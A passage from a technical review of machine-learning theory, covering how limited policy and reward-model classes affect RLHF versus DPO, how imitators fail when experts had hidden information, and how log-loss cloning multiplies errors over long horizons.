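Shi and colleagues tested their four cases with GPT-2-large, a language model from 2019 with 774 million parameters. They first fine-tuned it on 5,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about the safety of chatbot responses. An existing reward model for harmlessness, also based on GPT-2-large, served as the true reward. They weakened each class by training only part of a network:

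- The flexible policy trained all its layers. The limited one kept the first half of its layers fixed.
- The flexible reward model was the true reward itself. The limited one started from the fine-tuned language model and learned from 9,000 comparisons, with only its last layer and its output stage free to change.

The researchers then trained policies with RLHF and online DPO, using three random seeds. RLHF did better when only the policy was limited. DPO did better when only the reward model was limited and when both were, and they attribute the second result to the weakness of the reward model. When both model classes were flexible, RLHF's advantage over online DPO grew as they scaled the true reward from 0.4 to 4, as their analysis of PILAF predicts.

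A separate test of data efficiency used DPO and ordinary reward models trained on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons. The ordinary reward models ranked responses more accurately when data were scarce.

The main experiment does not fully isolate the effect of size. Online DPO received exact preference probabilities from the true reward for its new responses, while the limited reward model learned from a fixed set of comparisons. The reward model therefore had less information as well as fewer adjustable parameters. RLHF's second stage also used a more stable regression in place of the usual reinforcement learning algorithm. The regression fits differences in implicit reward to differences in the reward model's scores, which makes this version of RLHF more similar to DPO than the standard version is.

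### Evidence from larger models

Shi and colleagues cite several larger studies that fit their predictions. In 2024, Shusheng Xu and colleagues found that RLHF beat DPO on Llama models when it had a perfect reward signal, and Ivison and colleagues found that RLHF could beat DPO on Tulu 2 models when the reward model was good. DPO beat RLHF in a test in Rafailov and colleagues' original DPO paper, and Shi and colleagues point out that the reward model in that test was based on GPT-2-large and had little training. Gokul Swamy and colleagues found that online DPO improved little on ordinary DPO for a model with 1.4 billion parameters, which Shi and colleagues take as a sign that the policy was too small.

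None of these studies varied the reward model class and the language model class separately. It is also easy to make a result fit the theory by calling the reward model weak after RLHF has done worse than DPO.

A later paper, *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026), compared training methods on Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes, using GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. At 1.5 billion parameters, the model trained with an online reinforcement learning method answered 58.0% of test problems correctly, and the one trained with DPO answered 49.1%. This fits the prediction that a small policy does better with reinforcement learning. But at 0.5 billion parameters, where the advantage should be at least as large, DPO was slightly ahead, with 34.0% against 32.5%.

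The ranking of methods also changed with model size. SimPO, a DPO variant without a reference policy, scored more than ten points below DPO at 1.5 billion parameters but two points above it at 7 billion. In a separate test at 1.5 billion, Li compared 19 variants, not including AuxDPO, with ordinary DPO and found none significantly better.

Li's results show that a comparison at one model size may not hold at another, but they don't show that misspecification is the reason. The online method trained on new responses and DPO on a fixed set, so they differed in their data as well as their objective. Li did not run the online methods above 1.5 billion parameters, so the results don't compare reinforcement learning with DPO for the larger models. The tests also measure maths scores, which depend heavily on the exact format of the answer, rather than human preferences.

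The largest model in any of the new experiments has 8 billion parameters, and the only experiment that limits the reward model and the policy separately uses GPT-2. Leading developers train much larger models, whose policy classes may come closer to containing the optimal policy. That would make DPO's projection less harmful, but these experiments do not measure how close such models come. Training all of a large model also gives a much larger policy class than training a small add-on to it, so a developer who trains only an add-on may still have a limited policy. In that case, an accurate reward model is a reason to choose RLHF. If only DPO is feasible, balancing the comparisons across pairs reduces the risk that it makes the policy worse.

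## Imitators that lack information the demonstrator had

A policy network can be large enough for its task and still fail to copy an expert, because the expert had information that is missing from the network's input. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of drivers who know the weather forecast and slow down when there may be ice, even if the ice is invisible. A self-driving car that learns from recordings of these drivers does not get the forecast. Suppose half the recorded days are icy, the road always looks the same, and people drive at 30 km/h on icy days and 60 km/h on the others. At the start of a trip, the car can copy them most closely by choosing each speed half the time, so it drives at 60 km/h on half of the icy days. A bigger network would not help, and neither would more recordings, because they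 would show the same even split.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, study imitation problems in which each episode has a fixed context $c$ that the expert sees and the learner does not. The expert's policy is $\pi^E(a \mid s, c)$, but the learner's class contains only policies $\pi(a \mid h)$ that depend on the history $h$ of states and actions so far. If two contexts can produce the same history and the expert acts differently in them, the expert's policy lies outside the class.

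Once the car has braked and skidded, a policy that uses the history can slow down as the drivers did. Swamy and colleagues call a problem asymptotically realizable if the learner can eventually act as well as the expert, even though it cannot at first. They average the learner's shortfall per step over a very long episode, so early mistakes count for little if the learner recovers from them.

### How a wrong first guess gets repeated

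Using the history introduces a new error, which *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains with two boxes. One contains a prize and the other a frog, and an expert who knows which is which opens the one with the prize. In recordings of the expert, the opened box therefore always contains the prize. A model trained on these recordings doesn't know where the prize is, so it has to pick a box at random. It then predicts with certainty that this box contains the prize, when the true chance is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this mistake self-delusion, because the model treats its own choice as evidence of where the prize is, as the expert's choice was.

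Their second example has five slot-machine arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which is best and picks it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. Suppose arm 1 is best, and a model that has learned these probabilities happens to start with arm 3 and wins nothing. If it treats its own pick like one of the expert's, Bayes' rule gives these weights for which arm is best:

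$$\text{arm 3: } 0.6 \times 0.25 = 0.15, \qquad \text{each other arm: } 0.1 \times 0.75 = 0.075$$

Arm 3 now has a probability of 33%, up from 20%, although it has just failed to pay out. The correct calculation leaves out the 0.6 and the 0.1, because a random pick says nothing about the arms. It gives 8% for arm 3 and 23% for each of the others. In general, with $c$ for the hidden context, $a$ for the action and $o$ for the result, the deluded calculation is

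$$P(c \mid a, o) \propto P(c)\,P(a \mid c)\,P(o \mid c, a)$$

The correct one drops the middle factor, $P(a \mid c)$. It treats the action as an intervention, something the model did without knowing $c$.

In the deluded calculation, picking arm 3 multiplies its odds of being the best arm, relative to any other arm, by 6, and a failure divides them by 3. Each failed pull therefore doubles the odds, and after ten failures in a row the model assigns a 99.6% probability to arm 3 being best. Ortega and colleagues ran this model three times for twenty rounds. In one run it chose arm 3 nineteen times and won five times, and in another it also settled on a wrong arm. When they treated the model's past actions as interventions, all three runs moved towards the best arm.

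### A sharp transition

Swamy and colleagues tested a similar five-arm problem over 2,000 steps, varying how often the expert made mistakes and how often the feedback was misleading. One learner counted its own actions as evidence, as cloning from recorded histories does. The other ignored its own actions, as happens when training uses the learner's own behaviour, and it matched the expert whenever the feedback carried any information. The cloned learner matched the expert in some settings, but a slight change in either error rate could make it repeat its random first choice indefinitely, which is right in only one episode in five. Both learners used exact Bayesian calculations, so neither a shortage of data nor a small network explains the difference.

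The numbers from Ortega and colleagues' example show why the change is abrupt. Suppose the learner is almost certain of a wrong arm. Like the expert, it then picks its favourite 60% of the time and the arm that is really best 10% of the time. Counting these picks as evidence raises the log-odds of the wrong arm against the best one by $(0.6-0.1)\log 6 \approx 0.90$ per round on average. If feedback is misleading with probability $\varepsilon$, it lowers them by

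$$0.7\,(1-2\varepsilon)\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

This is 0.38 when $\varepsilon$ is 25% and 1.23 when it is 10%. The two effects balance when $\varepsilon$ is just over 14%. Below that, the learner eventually abandons any wrong arm, but above it a wrong belief tends to grow stronger and can last forever.

A less reliable expert can be easier to learn from, because each pick reveals less about the context. If the expert chose the best arm only 40% of the time, the learner's picks would add about 0.25 per round and feedback with a 25% error rate would subtract 0.30, so the learner would recover. Swamy and colleagues also found that cloning worked over a wider range of feedback errors as the expert made more mistakes.

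### Running robots with a hidden target speed

They also tested neural networks on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Ant, that had to run at a target speed. The HalfCheetah learner observed only whether it was too fast or too slow, and the Ant learner observed the target only after 200 steps. They compared behaviour cloning with DAgger, in which the learner acts, the expert says what they would have done in each situation it reaches, and the learner retrains on the answers.

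Adding the last five time steps to the input made cloning worse on both robots. It did not sharply reduce DAgger's reward, and DAgger eventually predicted the expert's actions better with the history than without it. Both methods had expert labels on 25 episodes, and DAgger received labels on at least 180 more. Its advantage over cloning may therefore partly come from more data, but that does not explain why the history hurt cloning.

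Swamy and colleagues' theorem supports the same conclusion. For methods that train on the learner's own behaviour, the long-run average shortfall depends on the errors that remain late in the episode, whereas the bound for cloning adds up the errors from every step, including the early ones that a hidden context makes unavoidable. DAgger's guarantee also contains a factor that grows with the difficulty of recovering from a mistake, so the guarantee is of little use where one wrong guess sends the car off the road.

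### The brake light

Engineers have long seen self-driving cars repeat their previous action. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) illustrates a related error with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. Suppose the driver starts or stops braking once every 50 video frames. The rule "brake if the light is on" then predicts 98% of the frames correctly, but a car that follows it never starts to brake. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) contrasts this car with one that has to rely on the view of the road because the dashboard was masked in its training images, which were otherwise the same.

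If the camera shows everything the driver reacted to, the right policy is in the class, so the failure is bad generalisation, not misspecification, and masking the light can fix it. But if the driver braked because of a siren that the camera did not record, masking the light removes the shortcut without supplying the missing information.

Such errors are still common. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) calls them a persistent hazard in imitation learning and says that each known case has needed either its own fix or expensive queries to an expert. No one has shown that a fix for one case works in another.

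### When copying can work at all

Some missing information does no harm. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2020) gives an exact condition for a single decision, based on a causal diagram, in which arrows show what influences what. The imitator needs a set of observations $Z$ such that, once $Z$ is known, the only remaining link between the expert's action and the outcome is the action's own effect. The imitator can then achieve the expert's results by copying the expert's action probabilities given $Z$, even if nobody recorded the outcomes. Without such a set, the diagram alone cannot guarantee success.

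In their example, a drone films motorway traffic and records each car's speed and position, but not the tail light of the car in front, which the driver behind can see. In their numerical version, the light is on half the time whatever the positions are, and the right acceleration depends on it. The driver always gets it right and scores 1. Any policy that uses only the positions scores 0.5, including a perfect copy of the driver's behaviour given those positions. The copy would do as well as the driver if the light affected what the driver did but not what was safe.

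When the condition fails, the recorded probabilities sometimes still allow successful imitation, and Zhang and colleagues develop a method for finding such cases. The learner can also use its history of observations to infer the missing context, but only if that context lasts. Swamy and colleagues restrict their analysis to fixed contexts because a learner can't accumulate evidence about a context that changes at every step and has only momentary effects.

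### When the hidden context changes

Recordings that omit context can mislead a learner even if it will see that context after deployment. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem. Suppose two types of patient need different drugs, and a clinic's records show that 70% of patients received drug 1 but not which type each patient was. In the hospital that will use the system, 70% of patients are type A. A learner that assumes the clinic had the same mix will conclude that type A needs drug 1. If 70% of the clinic's patients were actually type B, the system will give every patient the wrong drug.

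Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that such reversals are possible when the context affects rewards but not how actions change the state, and there are at least as many contexts as actions. Two experts with different policies can then produce identical data, and copying the wrong one can give the worst possible result. If the context affects only how the state changes, and every context met in deployment also occurs in the data, any deterministic policy that takes each action in each state as often as the expert did is optimal. When the true reward is known, their algorithm combines the expert data with reinforcement learning to find an optimal policy despite the shift.

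If the context stays hidden after deployment, a shift in the distribution of contexts gives the learner a wrong prior over them. A learner that doesn't treat its own actions as evidence about the context can correct this prior as feedback comes in, unless it faces a context that never occurred in training.

### What each remedy needs

Most ways of preventing self-delusion need more than a fixed set of recorded demonstrations. Ortega and colleagues' method, counterfactual teaching, resembles DAgger. The expert sees the context, but the learner does not. At each step, the learner predicts the expert's action and takes an action of its own. The expert then reveals what they would have done, and training corrects the learner's prediction. The episode continues from the learner's action. Because the learner chose its actions without seeing the context, it learns not to treat them as evidence about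 the context.

Recordings cannot replace the expert here. Once the learner's action differs from the recorded one, the recording no longer shows what would happen next. Switching to another recording that starts with the learner's action does not help, because that recording may come from a different context.

Even with unlimited access to the expert, an imitator gets no demonstration of how to identify the context, because the expert already knows it. A driver who has heard the forecast, for example, has no need to test the brakes. Vuorio and colleagues note that the policy which correctly ignores its own actions may still take longer than necessary to identify the context, because identifying it quickly can require deliberate exploration.

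If the expert is unavailable, inverse reinforcement learning can adjust the policy until its behaviour is hard to distinguish from the expert's. Swamy and colleagues' guarantee covers this method, but the method needs the real environment or a simulator. Vuorio and colleagues also point out that the adversarial training it usually involves can be unstable.

One proposed method instead has the learner explore the environment and train a model to infer the context from how the environment responds. The learner uses this model to fill in the context missing from the expert's recordings, then uses ordinary behavioural cloning to learn what the expert does in each context. After deployment, it uses the same model to infer the context from new observations. The method assumes that the context stays fixed within an episode.

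Vuorio and colleagues also prove that recordings alone can be enough if there are infinitely many of them, each is infinitely long, and the expert tries every action in every state infinitely often. Each recording then shows both how its environment behaves and what the expert does there. After deployment, the learner can give most weight to recordings from environments that respond like its own. Real experts, especially the most reliable ones, rarely try every action.

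Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, work from recordings alone under different assumptions. In their example, airline staff set profit margins using knowledge of seasonal demand that the data omit. Fluctuating operating costs, which the staff do not know in advance, also affect the final prices. The recorded price is therefore the intended price plus noise, and the noise also affects what happens later. If costs from $k$ steps ago reveal nothing about costs now, the history up to that point, $h_{t-k}$, can serve as an instrumental variable: it helps predict the current situation but is unrelated to the current noise. The method looks for a policy $\pi$ that satisfies

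$$\mathbb{E}\big[a_t - \pi(h_t) \mid h_{t-k}\big] = 0$$

Their algorithm, DML-IL, learns to generate the latest $k$ steps from the older history and then fits the policy to these generated histories.

In a simulated ticket market, DML-IL came closest to the expert, while cloning did little better than random choice, whether or not it used the history. DML-IL also did best on three simulated robots with hidden target speeds. Its advantage shrank as $k$ grew, and at $k = 20$ in the ticket market it did about as well as a method that ignores seasonal demand. Over $T$ steps, DML-IL falls short of the expert by at most $T^2(c\varepsilon\nu + 2\delta)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the learning error, $\nu$ measures how weak the instrument is, $c$ depends on the noise, and $\delta$ measures how much of what the expert saw remains unknown given the history. More data can reduce $\varepsilon$ but not $\delta$.

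The noise must also be additive, and the designer needs an upper bound on $k$, which data generally cannot verify. The method does not cure self-delusion either. Its target is the expert's average action given a history in which the expert chose the actions, so without noise it has the same target as cloning with history.

In robotics, a designer can sometimes supply part of the missing information. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) trains a robot with partial vision to copy a teacher that sees everything. The robot receives its observation history and a plan computed from the initial scene.

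### Text whose authors knew more than they wrote

Language models learn to imitate writers who relied on facts and intentions that the text does not show. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical model that does not know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". People who name an author usually know the answer, so the model treats its own guess as evidence that Maxwell wrote the paper and bases further claims on it.

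One experiment tested the mechanism with a small transformer and a padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game and the other five varied, but the experts in the training data always knew the full code. The trained model therefore predicted that the lock would open after its first guess at the last five. After further training on its own games, including the failures, the gap between the predicted and true chance of opening, measured as a KL divergence, fell from 1.39 to 0.18. Its success rate barely changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%, because nothing in its input revealed the last five settings.

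An author's skill can also be a hidden context. In Douglas and colleagues' card game, playing three diamonds always wins, and opening with a heart wins half the time. A model trained on random players and asked to continue a winning game opens with a heart two thirds of the time, because few players who opened with a diamond went on to play two more. Hidden skill may help explain a result in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), where errors in a language model's context made further errors more likely. A text with mistakes probably has a careless author, so a good predictor should expect more mistakes. Showing the model only its most recent turns reduced the problem. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), larger models had the same problem, but letting models reason before each answer removed it.

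Evidence from slot-machine problems is harder to interpret. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma 2 models histories that repeated one arm up to 100 times. The 2-billion-parameter model chose the most frequent arm 96% of the time, and the 27-billion-parameter model 14% of the time. They suspect that this tendency comes from supervised pretraining. If so, the larger model's result suggests that scale can help when the training text comes from both informed and uninformed authors, perhaps because the model detects that the history is not an expert's. Reinforcement learning on the models' own attempts increased exploration, but it stayed below the optimum.

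However, models can also stop exploring too early when the demonstrator had no hidden information. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, trained language models to imitate UCB, a standard algorithm that uses only the results so far. The trained models performed about as well as standard algorithms, even over horizons six times longer than in training. But both these models and models trained with reinforcement learning were more likely than untrained models to abandon the best arm early. Early commitment alone is therefore weak evidence of self-delusion.

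On-policy self-distillation, a newer training method, deliberately gives the teacher more information than the student. The student model writes an answer to a problem. The teacher, a copy of the same model that has seen the reference solution, then gives probabilities for each next token, and training moves the student towards them. The student gets advice on its own text, as in DAgger, but *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), which reviews the method for mathematical reasoning, reports that the student can learn shortcuts that depend on the solution and that its range of reasoning can narrow. Some follow-up work measured score drops of up to 17% in models trained to reason at length.

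One likely reason is that a teacher who knows the answer has little need to express doubt or check alternatives. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) found that this training can suppress expressions of uncertainty. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) tested how much such expressions matter by fine-tuning four models on 800 of their own solutions written without them. One model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, fell from 50% to 30%, and the other three also got worse. The benchmark has only thirty questions, so the smallest drop, from 16.7% to 10%, was a difference of two correct answers.

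When self-distillation improves a model, the gain may not come from showing the teacher the solution. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) shows that a teacher in reasoning mode can improve a student with reasoning mode off, even if neither has seen a solution. A maths problem already determines its answer, so the student lacks the ability to work it out, rather than information.

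## Demonstrations that the learner's policy class cannot copy

A learner can have all the information an expert had and still be unable to copy what the expert did. A small language model that learns from a large one may be unable to represent the larger model's probabilities, and a robot with stiff joints cannot repeat every movement a person shows it. Training then has to select an imperfect policy, and over a long episode, which one it selects can matter more than the policy class's limits.

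### Scattered and concentrated errors

Suppose an expert has one correct answer to every prompt, each 1,000 tokens long, and the policy class contains just two policies:

- The concentrated policy is perfect on 999 prompts in 1,000. On the remaining one it gives the correct token a probability of only 25% at every step.
- The scattered policy gives the correct token a probability of 99.9% at every step, on every prompt.

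Both policies write about one wrong token per thousand, but the concentrated policy gets only 0.1% of its answers wrong, while the scattered policy makes at least one mistake in 63% of its answers ($1 - 0.999^{1000}$).

Ordinary training minimises the log-loss, the sum of $-\log \pi(a)$ over the expert's tokens. The average loss per answer is 1.39 for the concentrated policy and 1.00 for the scattered one. Training therefore selects the scattered policy, even though it spoils 632 times as many answers. More data makes this choice more certain. The example simplifies one by Rohatgi and colleagues, whose work on next-token prediction is the source of the multiplier $H$ at the start of this reference.

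They measure the distance between two policies over whole sequences $o$, with the squared Hellinger distance:

$$D_H^2(P,Q) = \sum_o \Big(\sqrt{P(o)} - \sqrt{Q(o)}\Big)^2$$

The squared Hellinger distance between two policies, $D_H^2$, ranges from 0 to 2. If someone rates every complete answer from 0 to 1, the average ratings of the two policies differ by at most $D_H$. The squared distance from the expert is 0.002 for the concentrated policy and 0.79 for the scattered policy.

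A long horizon therefore does harm in two ways. First, small errors at each step accumulate, and if the class contained only the scattered policy, no method of choosing from it could avoid the 63%. Second, log-loss training can fail to select a much better policy that the class contains, though a different algorithm might find it.

### Why the log-loss multiplies the error

The log-loss has no upper limit. On its one bad prompt, the concentrated policy has a loss of 1,386, which outweighs its perfect record on the other 999. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that log-loss training can produce a policy whose squared distance from the expert is about $H \log W$ times the smallest available, where $W$ is the largest ratio between the expert's probability for an action and a candidate's (4 in the example). They also prove that this multiplier is never much larger, apart from a factor that depends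 on how confident the guarantee has to be. A candidate that gives zero probability to something the expert does even once has infinite loss, so without a limit on $W$ the multiplier can be infinite too.

Two changes to training help somewhat. Training several policies on separate parts of the data and comparing them on fresh data removes the extra factor for confidence. If the expert is a model whose probabilities the learner can see, mixing a little of the expert's probability into the candidate's at each step replaces $\log W$ with a factor that grows only logarithmically in $H$ and the amount of data.

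Neither change removes $H$. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any method that chooses the policy one step at a time, with separate parameters for each step, has a multiplier of order $H$ in some problem. But in their construction the best candidate's squared distance is only $2^{-H}$. For 20 steps that is about one in a million, which would be harmless even if multiplied by 20. The theorem therefore shows that no such method can guarantee a smaller multiplier, but not that every such method can turn a noticeable mismatch into a large one, as the log-loss does. It also doesn't cover language models, which share parameters across steps.

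### An estimator that works, and why it is hard to compute

In principle, the same recordings are enough to avoid the factor $H$. The ρ-estimator, which Rohatgi and colleagues take from the statistics literature, compares candidates in pairs over whole sequences:

$$\hat\pi = \arg\min_{\pi}\,\max_{\pi'}\, \sum_i \tau\!\left(\frac{P_\pi(o_i)}{P_{\pi'}(o_i)}\right), \qquad \tau(x) = \frac{1-\sqrt{x}}{1+\sqrt{x}}$$

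Since $\tau$ always lies between −1 and 1, no single sequence can dominate. In the example, the bad prompt counts one point against the concentrated policy, while each of the other 999 counts about a quarter of a point in its favour, so the estimator selects that policy. In general, the selected policy's squared distance from the expert is at most a constant times the best candidate's, plus statistical error. The constant in the proof is 68, which gives a bound of 0.14 for the example. If the best candidate's squared distance is above 0.03, the bound exceeds 2, the maximum possible squared distance, and is uninformative.

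Comparing a handful of candidates takes little computation. For a neural network, it means searching for a policy that compares well with every other setting of the weights. Rohatgi and colleagues show that an efficient shortcut is unlikely to exist even for a much simpler class, in which the features of the text are fixed and training adjusts only their weights. Their proof uses the problem of learning parities with noise. Each label indicates whether a hidden subset of bits contains an odd or even number of ones, but some of the labels are wrong. Cryptographers believe that no efficient algorithm can find the subset. Rohatgi and colleagues spread this problem over the steps of a sequence so that each token reveals almost nothing. If the cryptographic assumption holds, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a multiplier that grows more slowly than every power of $H$. The theorem does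 not rule out a multiplier such as $\sqrt{H}$.

For texts with only two kinds of token, they also give an algorithm that uses more computation to gain accuracy. It cuts the sequence into blocks of $K$ tokens, applies a relaxed ρ-estimator to each block, and reduces the multiplier to about $H/K$. The running time is polynomial for any fixed $K$ but rises steeply with $K$. For 1,000 steps, an extra error of 0.01 and a 5% chance of failure, with the theorem's unspecified constants set to one, the guarantee requires about $6 \times 10^{12}$ sequences for $K = 2$ and $10^{84}$ for $K = 10$. These are upper bounds, and learning in blocks may be useful without the guarantee, but the algorithm as it stands shows only that the trade-off is possible.

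A multiplier matters only if some candidate is close to the expert over whole sequences, which may not be realistic. A language model with a small, scattered error at every token is already far from its target after 1,000 tokens. Rohatgi and colleagues themselves doubt that this measure of mismatch suits the first stage of training a language model, and they call for one that still gives useful guarantees when the mismatch is large.

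### Cloning without a horizon penalty

When the expert is in the class, the picture is much better. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove that log-loss cloning of a deterministic expert then loses, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no more than

$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $R$ is the largest possible total reward, $|\Pi|$ the number of policies in the class and $n$ the number of demonstrations. With a million policies, 10,000 demonstrations and $\delta = 5\%$, the bound is 1.4% of $R$, whether the episode has ten steps or a thousand. An older analysis, which counted wrong actions at each step, has an extra factor of $H$ and is uninformative at a thousand steps.

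The improvement comes from considering the probability that the learner departs from the expert at least once during an episode. This probability is the same whichever of them is acting, because they pass through the same states until they first disagree. Recordings of the expert are therefore enough to measure it correctly, even though they do not show where the learner goes after a mistake. The result also requires a policy class whose complexity does not grow with the horizon, such as one that uses the same network at every step.

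Foster and colleagues ran experiments in which the learner had the same architecture as the expert, so the expert was in the class. The loss did not grow with the horizon for a simulated walking robot or the Atari game Beamrider, but it did for a language task that required closing a series of brackets in the right order. Longer sequences in that task needed a more complex expert, so lengthening a task can put the expert outside a class of fixed size.

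This argument requires the expert to be in the policy class. A deterministic expert has a log-loss of zero on its own recordings, and any candidate that fits them as well must be close to the expert. If the expert is not in the class, training only compares the candidates with one another, and a few bad episodes can give the best one a poor score. Foster and colleagues note that when cloning minimises the number of wrong actions, the lost reward can be of order $RH\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the share of steps on which the best candidate errs. With an error rate of 0.1% over 1,000 steps, $RH\varepsilon$ equals the entire reward.

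The guarantee based on chi-squared divergence has no factor $H$, but it does not help in this example because the concentrated policy's divergence from the expert is extremely large. The guarantee compares the learner only with the scattered policy, which log-loss training selects anyway.

### Starting the learner where the expert has been

A learner that can practise can also find out which of its mistakes are serious and avoid those first. Inverse reinforcement learning does this by alternating between finding a reward that separates the expert's behaviour from the learner's and finding a policy that does well under that reward. Finding such a policy can take exponentially long if every practice episode starts from the beginning, so efficient versions start many episodes from states in the expert's recordings.

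*Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) explains that this shortcut can fail when the learner is less able than the expert. The learner may be unable to reach the expert's states. For example, a humanoid robot might be able to finish a backflip from the halfway point but unable to get to that point. Or the learner may reach the expert's states but be unable to continue as the expert would, as when a robot can match the expert's speed but cannot steer around obstacles at that speed.

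Suppose the expert crosses a ten-step beam to a prize worth 10, and a detour leads to a prize worth 5. The learner has a 20% chance of falling at each step of the beam, so it succeeds 80% of the time from the last step but only 11% of the time from the first, which makes the full crossing worth about 1.1. The detour would be better, but no practice episode starts on the detour because the expert never took it. If the learner has not learned to follow the detour, trying it at the fork earns nothing, and the beam still looks like the better choice.

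Without further assumptions, a learner cannot always find a good policy efficiently. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues cite a theorem under which the search can take about as many queries as there are policies in the class, up to a limit of $2^H$, which is about a billion for thirty steps. This holds even if the learner can ask the expert how good any action is. Few demonstrations are enough if the learner knows how its actions change the state, because it can then run a tournament between all pairs of policies, but this is as impractical for large classes as the ρ-estimator.

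Their condition for efficient learning, reward-agnostic policy completeness, does not require the learner to match the expert's actions. It requires the class to contain policies that can improve on the current one nearly as much as freely chosen actions could:

$$\epsilon_\Pi = \max_{\pi,\,r}\Big(\mathbb{E}_s\big[\max_a A_r^{\pi}(s,a)\big] - \max_{\pi' \in \Pi}\mathbb{E}_{s,\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A_r^{\pi}(s,a)\big]\Big)$$

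Here $s$ is a state the expert visits, and the advantage $A_r^{\pi}(s,a)$ is how much more reward $r$ the learner would get by taking action $a$ once and then following $\pi$ than by following $\pi$ throughout. With enough practice, the learner falls short of the expert by at most $H\epsilon_\Pi$.

This is linear in the horizon only if $\epsilon_\Pi$ stays small. Suppose an episode has 1,000 steps, each with a reward of up to 1, and the class cannot take the right action in 0.1% of the expert's states. If each wrong action loses one point, $\epsilon_\Pi$ is 0.001 and the bound is a loss of 1 point out of 1,000. If each wrong action loses all the remaining reward, 500 points on average, $\epsilon_\Pi$ is 0.5 and the bound is 500. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues acknowledge that their condition does not capture whether a policy can recover from its mistakes.

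They also prove that practice should start from states that the best policy in the class would visit. Nobody knows that policy in advance, but other recordings, such as clumsy demonstrations by a robot with the same body, may cover its states. The benefit depends on how many such recordings there are and how often they visit the states that policy frequents.

In the first experiments, a simulated four-legged robot had to find its way through a maze. In one version a barrier blocked the expert's route, and in the other a time limit kept the robot from reaching the second half of the maze. Starting practice from states on a feasible route sped up learning in both versions, and with the barrier it was the only interactive method that solved the task. In a second set of experiments, the learner's limbs and joints differed from the expert's, so the learner could not be placed in the expert's positions.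 Starting from feasible states again worked better than starting at the beginning, and cloning did consistently badly.

The extra states in these tests came from the best policy the learner could have played, which a designer normally doesn't have. The results support the explanation of why expert states mislead, but ordinary recordings would probably help less than these tests suggest.

### Learners that may stop

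Every method so far requires the learner to act at each step, even where no candidate policy gives a good action. In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) let the learner stop or hand control to the expert. The learner has complete recordings from a training environment, but only the states the expert visited in a new environment where actions have different effects.

For deterministic policies, the algorithm picks one policy that fits the recordings and a small set of others, called validators, that also fit them. The learner follows the first policy until any validator would take a different action, then stops. The recorded states from the new environment help the algorithm choose validators that would act differently from the first policy before the learner departs from the expert. For stochastic policies, small differences are normal, so the learner stops only once the differences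 in probabilities add up to more than a fixed threshold.

If the expert is outside the class, perhaps no candidate fits all the recordings. The algorithm then allows validators that contradict some of them, at a penalty. Let $\Delta$ be the best candidate's chance of departing from the expert anywhere in an episode, in whichever environment this is likelier. With unlimited data, a committee of $K$ and a penalty weight also equal to $K$, Goel and colleagues bound the average chance of stopping in the training environment by

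$$4(K+1)\Delta + \frac{2}{K}$$

Almost the same expression bounds the extra cost before stopping, as a fraction of the largest possible cost. A larger committee misses fewer errors but raises more false alarms, and the committee size that best balances the two makes both bounds grow as $\sqrt{\Delta}$.

For a mismatch of $\Delta = 0.1\%$, a committee of 22 gives bounds of about 18%. Reducing $\Delta$ tenfold lowers them only to about 6%. This is a weak form of graceful degradation, because the bounds do not jump suddenly but their ratio to $\Delta$ grows without limit as $\Delta$ shrinks. Above a $\Delta$ of about 2.5%, the bounds are uninformative. If errors are scattered over 1,000 steps, the best candidate can therefore err on at most about one step in 40,000 for the bounds to be informative. Validators from the same class also cannot flag a mistake that they all make.

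Goel and colleagues changed the dynamics of five simulated tasks, for example by making a pendulum 40% heavier, and handed control to the expert when the learner stopped. This closed 99.8% of the performance gap between plain cloning and the expert for the pendulum and 51% for a two-legged walker with weaker motors. The learner stopped in under 3% of training episodes on both tasks. It gained nothing when the walker was shoved once, because the states that followed looked familiar. Carefully chosen validators clearly outperformed a random committee only for the pendulum. The tests varied the environment but not the size of the policy class, so they provide little evidence about the $\sqrt{\Delta}$ bound.

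### What each design requires

The guarantees use different measures of mismatch, so the last column shows how each one grows and does not rank the designs.

| Design | Data from the expert | Other requirements | How the mismatch enters the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-loss cloning | Recordings | Ordinary training | Squared distance times $H\log W$ |
| ρ-estimator | Recordings | Search that is impractical for large classes | Squared distance times a constant |
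| Blocks of $K$ tokens | Recordings | Two kinds of token; cost rises steeply with $K$ | Squared distance times $H/K$ |
| Practice from chosen states | Recordings | A simulator that can start anywhere | $H$ times the completeness error |
| Stopping early | Recordings, plus states from the new environment | Permission to stop; no efficient algorithm yet for an expert outside the class | Square root of $\Delta$ |

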